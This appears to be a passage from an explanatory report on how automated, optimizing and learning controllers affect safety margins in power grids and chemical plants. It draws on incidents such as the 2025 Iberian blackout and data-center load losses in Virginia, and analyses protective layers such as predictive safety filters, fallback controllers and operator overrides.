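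Shared software can synchronize equipment even without a price signal. WattClarity's *AEMO incident report released, on Frequency Spike due to Self-Forecast Vendor glitch* concerns an Australian frequency excursion on 19 August 2025. Suppose 20 wind and solar farms each have a typical forecast error of 10 MW. The total error is typically about 45 MW if the errors are independent, because they partly cancel, but 200 MW if all 20 farms use the same faulty forecast.

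### How Australia's frequency response declined

Many generators can respond to frequency automatically within seconds. The usual rule is

$$\Delta P = \frac{P}{R}\cdot\frac{f_0 - f}{f_0},$$

where $P$ is the plant's rated power, $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $f$ is the actual frequency and $R$ is a setting called droop. With a droop of 5%, a 500 MW plant adds 20 MW when the frequency falls from 50 to 49.9 Hz.

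Suppose 40 such plants are running and another generator supplying 400 MW fails. If all 40 respond, and nothing else does, the frequency settles 0.05 Hz below normal. If one plant turns its response off, the deviation grows to 0.051 Hz, too small a change for anyone to notice. If 30 turn it off, the deviation is 0.2 Hz. Each owner who turns it off avoids extra movement, fuel use and wear at their own plant, but everyone on the grid shares the effect of the larger deviation.

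Something like this happened in Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the east and south of the country. In 2019, the market operator AEMO and Peter Sokolowski, a private individual, separately asked the rule-making body, AEMC, to require generators to respond to changes in grid frequency. According to AEMC's *Mandatory primary frequency response* (2020), both had found that generators were responding less than before. This had made it harder for AEMO to keep the grid secure and left the grid less able to withstand disturbances.

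AGL (2020), a large generating company, cited "declining frequency performance" in supporting a temporary requirement while the market developed ways to value and reward the service properly. Its support is good evidence that the problem was real, since AGL would have to meet the requirement itself.

AEMC made the rule in March 2020. *Mandatory PFR* (2020) requires every scheduled and semi-scheduled generator instructed to produce more than 0 MW to respond to frequency changes according to AEMO's settings. AEMO can approve variations or exemptions for individual plants. But a plant at full output can't add power whatever its settings, so a duty to respond doesn't by itself guarantee enough reserve.

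The rule was due to expire on 4 June 2023. In 2022, AEMC made it permanent and added payments for generators that help control frequency, because it considered the requirement alone an incomplete long-term solution. AGL (2021) had objected to a permanent duty, arguing that it would force inefficient providers to do work that others could do more cheaply. It proposed a market that could also specify minimum quantities for each region.

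AGL's objection is about cost and may well be right. If one plant can provide a megawatt of response for \$2 and another for \$10, dividing the work equally costs \$6 per megawatt on average. But a market can save money safely only if it buys enough response in total, so AGL's plan also needed someone to set a minimum margin for the whole grid.

Payment can also reward the wrong behavior. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern US states, paid batteries and other fast-responding resources to follow a fast signal called RegD, and scored them on how promptly and accurately they followed it. PJM designed the signal to average about zero over short periods so that batteries wouldn't run empty. During a longer shortage, the signal could therefore direct batteries to recharge while the grid still needed power. Batteries that followed it kept their high scores even though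 they made the shortage worse. PJM revised the signal in 2017.

### Prices that respond to their own effects

A price can also cause swings if customers react to it faster than the market operator can predict their reaction. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyzes a market that charges customers the wholesale price, which changes every five minutes in many US regions. The operator knows what generation costs but not how much customers are willing to pay. In the simplest version of the model, the operator assumes that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one.

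Suppose a 1% rise in price reduces demand by 0.3% and increases the supply generators offer by 0.5%. If the price is 10% too high, demand falls by 3%. The operator expects the low demand to continue, so it sets a price 6% too low. Customers then use 1.8% more than normal, and the next price is 3.6% too high. The swings shrink because customers respond less to price than generators do.

If automatic controllers make customers twice as responsive, a price 10% too high cuts demand by 6%, and the next price is 12% too low. The one after that is 14.4% too high. The swings grow even though every controller is buying the right amount for its owner at the current price.

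Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market is stable if the ratio of customers' price responsiveness to generators' stays below one at every price. A market that fails this condition may still be stable. Their model leaves out congested lines and limits on generator capacity, and it assumes there is always enough reserve, so it can show how swings in demand arise but not the point at which they exhaust the reserve.

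The operator's forecast matters as much as the customers' controllers. If the operator in the second example based its forecast on the average of the last two intervals, a 10% error would make prices 6% too low, then 2.4% too low, then 5% too high, after which the swings would die out. However, averaging would also make the forecast slower to reflect a real change in demand. Customers could also tell the operator in advance how much they would buy at each price, so that it could calculate the price that balances supply and demand instead of guessing.

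### Why a grid may return to its limits

A blackout often spreads because a failed line's power shifts to other lines and overloads them. Dobson and colleagues describe this with the average number of further failures each failure causes. One initial failure leads to 2 failures in total if that average is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. An average of one is a critical point, beyond which failures can keep multiplying until they spread through most of the grid. A more heavily loaded grid is closer to that point, because each line has less spare capacity to take on another's power.

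In models near a critical point, the probability of a blackout falls with its size as a power law, so large blackouts are less rare than most people would expect. Dobson and colleagues found approximate power laws in records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, with exponents between about −1.3 and −2. If cost is proportional to size, blackouts of 1,000 to 10,000 MW contribute as much to total expected cost as those of 100 to 1,000 MW when the exponent is −2, and 2.5 times as much when it is −1.6.

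To explain why a grid would run near its critical point, Dobson and colleagues added slow changes to a blackout model. Demand grows and economic pressure encourages fuller use of the network, so blackouts become more common. Engineers respond by strengthening the grid. Blackouts then become rarer, and it again makes economic sense to load the lines more heavily. In the version that Carreras and colleagues used, engineers increase the capacity of lines involved in a blackout by 7%, while demand grows by about 2% a year. If a line's load grew as fast as demand, it would use up the extra capacity in about three and a half years.

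Like Rasmussen's account of drift, the model sets growth and cost pressure against a reaction to accidents. It also suggests that preventing small blackouts could eventually lead to more large ones, because small blackouts prompt upgrades. Carreras and colleagues found that more frequent blackouts lowered overall line loading by prompting these upgrades.

The evidence for the model is mixed. *Obtaining statistics of cascading line outages spreading in an electric transmission network* (2015) reports that researchers validated it against historical statistics for the western North American grid. But *Scale-free cascading failures* (2024) says there isn't enough statistical evidence that real grids organize themselves in this way, and notes that other mechanisms can produce power laws. The pattern in the blackout records is consistent with a grid near its critical point, but it doesn't show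 how the grid got there.

The model includes an optimizer, which sets each generator's output by linear programming and may load some lines to their limits. But the slow return to thin margins comes from growing demand and decisions about when to build.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power in the first major European blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published the findings of a 49-member panel, which attributed the blackout to many interacting causes. The panel included regulators and was led by experts from two unaffected operators.

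Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the minute before the cascade. If they had been absorbing 1 MVAr of reactive power for every 5 MW of output, the cut would have removed about 100 MVAr of absorption and raised the voltage. EPRI (2025), a research institute for the electricity industry, notes that Spain had for many years required plants to be able to control voltage but hadn't used that capability.

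Conventional plants were supposed to provide voltage support, but some provided less than required. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) points out that falling short had no economic consequence. Shunt reactors could also have absorbed reactive power, but only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch them by hand, and had disconnected some a few minutes earlier when oscillations pulled the voltage down.

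Spain's voltage limits left little margin before generators could disconnect. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while Portugal's upper limit was 420 kV. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the margin between the permitted voltage and disconnection was at most 5 kV and sometimes zero. Portugal's limit would have left 15 to 20 kV. Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed.

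| Time | Generation lost in Spain |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW |

Each loss removed more absorption, which raised the voltage and disconnected more plants. By 12:33:21, the Iberian grid had lost its alternating-current links with France and Morocco. Emergency systems disconnected customers as designed, but engineers had built those systems mainly to handle generation shortages. Disconnecting customers doesn't correct high voltage and can raise it further.

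Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), blamed certain generators for not controlling voltage and said its own reactors and capacitors had operated correctly. That explanation serves its interests, and the panel's criticism of manual switching applies to the operator's side. Red Eléctrica also said the grid didn't lack inertia, the resistance to frequency changes that heavy spinning machines provide. The panel's simulations support that claim, showing that more inertia wouldn't have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

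Several kinds of control contributed to the blackout. Simple protection settings caused the disconnections, and a fixed rule tied reactive power to output. Optimization played a smaller part, through market schedules that led plants to change their output quickly. Plant owners could profit by following prices, but they had no reason to account for the voltage support lost when output fell. The panel doesn't name a learning controller among the causes.

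### Data centers that left together

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-center demand dropped off the grid in Virginia. The *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets North American reliability standards, traces the event to a failed lightning arrester on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to restore the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. The line's protection cleared each fault correctly within 66 milliseconds.

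The data centers switched to backup power to protect their computers and cooling. Many had a control that counted voltage dips and disconnected the site from the grid after a set number, typically three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of load disconnected at that moment. It stayed off the grid for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand.

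This control protects one building from a grid that seems unreliable, without optimizing or learning anything. It would do little harm if only one building had it. But many data centers on the same part of the grid used similar counters, so the counters all reached three together. If the third dip had come more than a minute after the first, a counter with the typical setting would not yet have reached three.

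The frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. But NERC warned that grid operators had traditionally planned for sudden losses of generation, not for losses of demand on this scale. When demand disappears, generators have to cut their output, and Power Magazine points out that those already at their minimum output can't go lower.

A much larger event followed on 22 July 2026. According to PJM, a mechanical failure took a 230 kV line in Northern Virginia out of service, and 2,970 MW of data-center demand left the grid. The voltage then rose, causing another 1,099 MW to leave. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 MW, or 3.8%, which is slightly less than the sum of the preliminary figures for the two waves. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand to within its permitted range in nine minutes.

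The second wave shows why operators can't judge the effect of a data center's protection from its own meters alone. Each data center that disconnected in the first wave made the voltage worse for those still connected. The Iberian cascade worked in a similar way, except that generators disconnected instead of data centers.

Reconnection can cause another shock. If the 1,260 MW of load from the 2024 event had returned within a minute, generators would have had to increase output by that amount just as quickly. If it had returned evenly over half an hour, they would have had to add only 42 MW a minute. NERC advises grid operators to include reconnection rates in their agreements with large customers.

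### Who will have to stay connected

Until now, US reliability standards haven't applied to data centers as electricity users. Six days before the July 2026 event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for computing loads. NERC must submit the first set by 31 December 2026, but PJM says this set won't include minimum requirements for staying connected through voltage or frequency disturbances. PJM expects those requirements in 2027.

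Cryptocurrency mines present the same problem, and NERC (2026) has published a separate review of how they respond to voltage dips. PJM saw it earlier with wind and solar plants, whose electronics were set to disconnect during minor disturbances, and approved voluntary guidelines for those plants in 2019.

Requiring data centers to stay connected during voltage dips would shift some risk back to them, and their owners may object that a dip can damage equipment or interrupt cooling. But the 2024 event suggests that the needs of the grid and the data centers are often compatible. Many data centers have batteries that can carry the load during a dip and return it to the grid once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. This protects the servers without removing demand from the grid for hours. The counters override this arrangement after several dips, so changing their settings could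 restore much of the shared margin at little cost.

### Learning controllers with separate rewards

None of these grid events required a learning controller, but learning could make similar behavior more common. Suppose 20 companies each control a fleet of batteries or chargers. Each saves \$10 for every megawatt of charging it moves into a cheap interval. If they move $X$ megawatts in total, the grid's balancing costs rise by $0.05X^2$ dollars, which the companies split equally.

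The best total for the group is 100 MW, where the next megawatt adds \$10 to the grid's costs. But each company pays only a twentieth of the cost it adds, so it profits from moving more charging until the total reaches 2,000 MW. Together, the companies then save \$20,000 but cause \$200,000 in balancing costs. Each fleet contributes only 100 MW, which could be well within its connection limit.

Twenty learning controllers, each rewarded only for its own company's results, would tend toward the larger total if they learned well, and better algorithms would get them there sooner. Charging each company the full balancing cost of its last megawatt would bring the total back to 100 MW, because that charge is the shadow price of the shared reserve.

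Researchers did something similar in the wind-farm simulation described earlier, penalizing learning agents for high blade loads. But they had one simulated farm, where they could measure the loads and set every agent's reward. On a grid, competing companies choose their own objectives, and the operator may not know how many of their controllers are about to respond to the same price.

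## Which protective layers keep a controller away from danger, and how do they fail?

A grid operator can't rewrite every company's objective, and even a plant's owner may not be able to set a penalty for every kind of harm. Plants therefore add other protective layers. The table lists them in order, from those inside the optimizer to those farthest outside it.

| Layer | How it works | What it guarantees | Assumption that can fail |
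|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in the objective | Harm worsens the controller's score | Nothing absolute, because savings can outweigh the cost | The cost covers the harm and is large enough |
| Uncertainty-based back-off | The controller keeps farther from a limit when its predictions are less certain | The limit holds with a chosen probability | The uncertainty estimate is right |
| Hard action bound | Software cuts off any command outside a fixed range | The command stays in range | Every combination of permitted commands is safe |
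| Predictive safety filter | Software changes any action that would leave no safe way back | The plant stays within its stated limits | The model of the plant is accurate enough |
| Fallback controller | A simpler controller takes over | The plant returns to a familiar way of running | The fallback can recover from the optimizer's operating point |
| Operator's override | A person switches the optimizer off | Someone can act on information the software lacks | That person notices in time and can still run the plant |
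| Independent trip | Separate equipment shuts the process down | Shutdown at a set value, apart from a small chance of failure | The trip shares no parts with the controller and rarely has to act |

### Penalties, back-off and bounds

Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, describe a common way to put a cost on crossing limits. The controller minimizes

$$J + \lambda_1\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\varepsilon\rVert_2^2,$$

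where $J$ is the ordinary cost, $\varepsilon$ lists how far the plan exceeds each limit, and the two weights set the size of the penalty. Suppose each degree above a 27 °C limit saves 2 an hour. A squared penalty of $10\varepsilon^2$ is so weak just above the limit that the controller settles at 27.1 °C. A linear penalty larger than the shadow price of 2 holds it at 27 °C. Engineers often use both terms, because the squared one discourages large violations. Neither term gives the controller a reason to stop below 27 °C.

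Back-off has to allow for more than ordinary prediction error, because an optimizer tends to select actions whose errors make them look better than they are. Suppose a controller compares 100 settings that would all bring a room to 27 °C, and each prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The lowest prediction will typically be about 25.7 °C. With a limit of 26.5 °C and a back-off of one standard deviation, the controller would accept that setting, and the room would end up half a degree over the limit.

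Offline RL can similarly overestimate the reward from actions that its training records don't contain, and then choose those actions. *HOFLON* (Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz, 2025) addresses this by penalizing actions that depart from the pattern of past operation. In simulated start-ups of a polymer reactor and product changes on a paper machine, its controller scored better on average than the best run in the records. But the penalty is a soft limit, so a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it. Staying close to past operation isn't always safe either, because operators sometimes overshoot a setpoint to finish a product change sooner, and the controller may copy the habit.

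An uncertainty estimate can also be wrong. Bloor and colleagues distinguish random variation within a known model from doubt about the model's structure. Schoellig and colleagues note that one common statistical method underestimates uncertainty when its model has the wrong form. If a cooling model has no variable for dirt on the coils, for example, the controller may keep the same back-off from its limits even as the coils get dirtier.

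*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of learned protection. A neural network estimates the cost of each possible action, and the software adjusts the proposed action to lower that cost before sending it to the plant. The network is designed so that the estimated cost is convex in the action, which keeps the search from getting stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. On a simulated polymer reactor, the method could outperform conventional control, and it remained stable during start-up and product changes. Because it needs no explicit list of limits, it is easy to add to an existing controller, but it also can't certify that an action respects any particular limit.

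Hard bounds are easier to verify, but each one limits only a single command. An AI system at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery in Japan adjusts 13 valves at once, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024). With an upper and a lower bound on each valve, there are 8,192 combinations of extreme positions. If engineers set each bound with the other valves in their usual positions, they may never have examined most of those combinations.

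### How a predictive safety filter works

A plant can be within its limits and already be certain to break one. Suppose a data hall with a 32 °C limit is at 31.7 °C and warmed by 0.6 °C in the last minute. Each minute, the cooling system can reduce the warming rate by at most 0.2 °C per minute. The hall will therefore warm by at least 0.4 °C in the next minute and cross the limit whatever the controller does.

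A predictive safety filter looks ahead to prevent this. The version in Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, takes the optimizer's proposed action $u_L$ and solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \lVert u_0-u_L\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad x_i\in\mathbb{X},\quad u_i\in\mathbb{U},\quad x_N\in\mathcal{S}.$$

Here $x_0$ is the plant's current state, $f$ is the model, and $\mathbb{X}$ and $\mathbb{U}$ are the permitted states and actions. The plan must end after $N$ steps in a safe set $\mathcal{S}$, where a simple known controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely. The filter applies only the first action, $u_0$, and keeps the rest of the plan as a recovery route. If such a route exists after the proposed action, the filter passes that action on unchanged.

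Suppose the hall is at 31.1 °C and has just warmed by 0.6 °C, and the optimizer proposes warming it by another 0.6 °C. Even the fastest recovery would then add 0.4 °C and 0.2 °C, bringing the hall to 32.3 °C. The filter therefore reduces the proposed step to 0.5 °C. Recovery then adds 0.3 °C and 0.1 °C, and the hall stops warming at exactly 32 °C.

The filter repeats this calculation at every step. If it can't find a new plan, Wabersich and Zeilinger's algorithm follows the remaining steps of the last safe plan and then switches to the simple controller.

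The full version allows for an uncertain model and guarantees that the plant will stay within its limits at all times with a probability of at least $p_\mathcal{S}$. If $p_\mathcal{S}$ is 99%, the plant has at most a 1% chance of ever breaking a limit. This is much stronger than the earlier guarantee of a 99% chance of staying within limits at each decision, which allowed about 14 minutes of violations a day.

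### Why a filtered optimizer still goes to the boundary

In the example, the hall ends up following the recovery plan. An optimizer that saves energy with warmer air will keep proposing more warmth, and the filter will allow 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.1, until the hall reaches its limit. It stays there because the filter minimizes the change to the proposed action, and its objective has no term for distance from the limit.

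Wabersich and Zeilinger present the filter as a way to turn a plant with limits into a safe system on which any RL algorithm can run, so the algorithm needs no limits of its own. If its reward keeps improving all the way to the boundary, the best policy it can learn for the filtered plant will take the plant to that boundary.

An engineer might try to keep the learner away from the limit by subtracting reward whenever the filter changes an action. The learner could then propose 0.5 instead of 0.6, which the filter would leave unchanged, but the hall would still reach 32 °C. To keep the hall cooler, the engineer has to lower the limit or add a penalty that starts below it.

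Other filter designs share this property. A control barrier function limits how much of the remaining margin the plant can use in one step, so the plant can keep moving toward the limit, but more slowly as it gets closer. If a hall is at 27 °C, 5 °C below its limit, and may use a fifth of its remaining margin each minute, it will have at least 4 °C left after one minute and 3.2 °C after two, but could have only 0.54 °C left after ten.

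Reachability methods calculate the largest set of states from which the plant can stay within its limits. They take a lot of computation because the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points for each variable, three variables need a million points and ten need $10^{20}$. Schoellig and colleagues explain that barrier functions usually take less computation but certify only part of the safe region. The uncertified part is slack that a better calculation could remove, like the unused safety budget described earlier.

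Operating at a safety limit can also wear out equipment. *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021) warns that the command can switch rapidly between the controller's choice and the filter's when the system is at a limit. This makes a race car's steering jerky and would wear out valves in a plant.

Even so, in Wang and colleagues' simulations, minimal corrections together with training by imitation prevented most of the violations that occurred with penalties alone.

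### When the model and the plant disagree

If the hall is at its 32 °C limit and the servers heat it by 0.05 °C a minute more than the model predicts, a plan meant to hold it there leaves it at 32.05 °C a minute later. No plan that starts above the limit can satisfy it at every step, so the filter's optimization problem has no solution. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail. They add a second calculation with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the plant back to where the original filter works. The plant may already have crossed its limit before this recovery mechanism helps.

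The 2018 filter reduces the need for recovery by tightening the limits along its plan. If the model can be wrong by up to 0.05 °C a minute, a simple version would require the hall to be below 31.95 °C after one minute, 31.90 °C after two and 31.80 °C after four. Real designs also account for later corrections by the controller. The size of this back-off depends on the error that engineers assume, so an actual error of 0.1 °C a minute would exceed the allowance.

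The filter also has to handle conditions for which it has no good model. Wabersich and Zeilinger's simplest version forbids plans that enter those conditions. As with BCOOLER's back-off, this protection could shrink as the plant collected more data, so engineers would need to record the permitted region as well as the stated limits.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, at Yokkaichi in Japan. Operators at one distillation column there used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers hadn't managed to do both.

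The control vendor Yokogawa used a simulator to train a reinforcement-learning controller for an ENEOS Materials chemical plant. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, reports that operators spent six months reviewing the software's recommendations and manually entering the ones they accepted. The software then took direct control of the valves within fixed rules. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The company left the alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe operation) in place, and operators could stop the software at any time.

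Yokogawa (2022) reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days without interruption in early 2022. Before the trial, engineers checked how it would have acted during past problems at the plant. Control Global reports that operators never had to take over and that the column made no product outside its specification. At 95% confidence, zero takeovers in 35 days is still compatible with an average of one every 12 days.

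Yokogawa (2023) reports that the trial continued for almost a year, using 40% less steam than manual control, and that ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the controller. In 2026, Sakura reported more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model.

All of this evidence comes from the vendor and its customer. The 40% is a reduction in the steam that operators had used to maintain the liquid level, so it isn't a saving for the whole plant or a comparison with a well-tuned automatic controller. The accounts also differ on how well the model worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* says a new, more stable version went into service after the 2022 shutdown.

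The column's objective is less likely to erode safety margins than one that rewards warmth or throughput alone, because the controller aims for a target level instead of pushing toward a limit. Staff say the model works within 5% of that target, and they hope to narrow the range to 2%. They could keep the room this frees as extra margin or use it to move the target.

### Larger units, with company evidence

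| Site | What the software controls | Start | What the companies claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves on a distillation column | January 2022 | 40% less steam than manual control |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki | Butadiene extraction | January 2023 | Better economy and efficiency than manual operation |
| ENEOS, Kawasaki | Crude oil distillation, with 13 valves | January 2024 | Better economy, stability and efficiency than manual operation |
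| Aramco, Fadhili | Removal of acid gases from natural gas | Announced in 2025 | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power |

The Kawasaki systems are separate from Yokogawa's. ENEOS Corporation developed them with the software company Preferred Networks, which announced the first in *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) and the second in *ENEOS and PFN Begin World’s First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024). ENEOS says in *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that both are in regular use and that the crude oil unit has 930 sensors to monitor.

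At Fadhili, in Saudi Arabia, several of Yokogawa's RL agents directly control the core of the gas-cleaning process. Yokogawa (2025) says it tested them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would still apply. The savings reported in Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) are initial results, and the companies were still evaluating the system. If the plant saves amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, by circulating less of it, the plant may have less spare capacity for a sudden rise in those gases, unless the old rate was wasteful.

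PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes Yokogawa's software as running on its own station above the plant's main control system. The software sends its commands through that system, so a software fault doesn't have to disable the alarms and interlocks below.

Neural-network controllers in refineries adjust setpoints within limits. According to a vendor's article in PTQ (2022), one such controller on a catalytic cracker gained about $40,000 a day by cutting the feed rate so the reactor could run hotter. The controller also reduced the need for staff to adjust the limits conservatively by hand, a practice that had been an informal protective layer.

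By 2026, learned controllers had progressed from controlling two valves to controlling whole process units at a few sites. In 2025, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues still called real deployments rare, particularly in chemical processing and power generation. The published results mostly cover savings and smooth operation. They don't show how often a bound, a filter or an interlock had to correct the software, so an outsider can't judge how well the protective layers work.

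### When something else has to take over

*Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018), a forerunner of the predictive filter, requires a usable backup controller at every moment. Many plants have a fallback that worked well for years from the operating points people used to choose, but it may not work from those an optimizing controller chooses.

Suppose the data hall is at 31.7 °C and warming by 0.4 °C a minute. A controller that can lower the rate by 0.2 each minute would stop the warming at 31.9 °C. If the fallback can lower the rate by only 0.1 each minute, the hall would warm by another 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 °C and reach 32.3 °C, so switching to the fallback would cause the violation.

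Schoellig and colleagues explain that model predictive shielding simulates the actual fallback controller from the state that a proposed action would lead to. If the fallback couldn't recover from that state, the fallback takes over immediately, while it still can. The simulation has to include the fallback's real delays and the handover time.

At Yokkaichi, the fallback from the RL controller is normal operation, in which people adjust the two valves. One round of adjustments every 15 minutes is about 35,000 rounds a year, and operators who joined after 2022 may have made very few of them. Staff say the software sometimes moves the valves in ways people would never think of, so an operator who takes over could find the column in an unfamiliar condition.

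Yokogawa argues that less manual work reduces stress and prevents human error. That is plausible on routine days, even if the crew becomes less able to take over on the rare occasions when it must. A plant could limit the loss of skill by scheduling regular periods of manual control. BCOOLER's alternate-day trials similarly kept the old controller in regular use.

The authority to stop the software may not be enough either. During the 35-day trial, unfamiliar valve movements made operators nervous, and they phoned a member of staff several times to ask whether they could switch the software off. They were evidently paying attention, but weren't sure they could act alone. If a column can overflow in ten minutes, a five-minute call uses up half the time for a response. Staff now report complete confidence in the model, which could make operators slower to doubt it.

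### Shared sensors, missing limits and busy trips

Protective layers are much less effective when they depend on the same part. Suppose a temperature sensor drifts low once in ten years, far enough for the controller to overheat the plant, and the automatic trip fails once in 100 demands. If the trip has its own sensor, the plant overheats without protection about once in 1,000 years. If the trip uses the controller's sensor, the fault that causes the overheating also keeps the trip from acting, so the plant overheats without protection once in ten years. Back-off, the filter and the fallback would also fail if they used the same reading.

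Several layers can also omit the same limit. In the earlier example of two parallel power lines, each flow was within its limit, but neither line could have carried both flows if the other failed. Suppose an RL tool advised a grid operator to load the lines that way. A hard bound, a filter and a person would all let the advice through if they checked only the present flows. A separate study of possible line failures would show the overload. Because a person has to carry out the advice, there is time for such a study, but a controller with direct authority would need the same check in its software.

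A trip can also give less protection if the plant calls on it too often, even though the trip itself is as reliable as before. An optimizer might run the plant so close to the trip point that the trip in the sensor example has to act every month instead of once in ten years. The plant would then be using the trip for routine control, and the trip would fail to prevent an accident about once in eight years.

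Likewise, an error in a safety filter's model will rarely matter if the filter changes one action in 1,000, but if it changes 400 in 1,000, the plant relies on that model all day. Engineers can log every action the filter changes, every switch to the fallback and every trip, and compare how often each occurs with the rates they assumed when they designed the layers.
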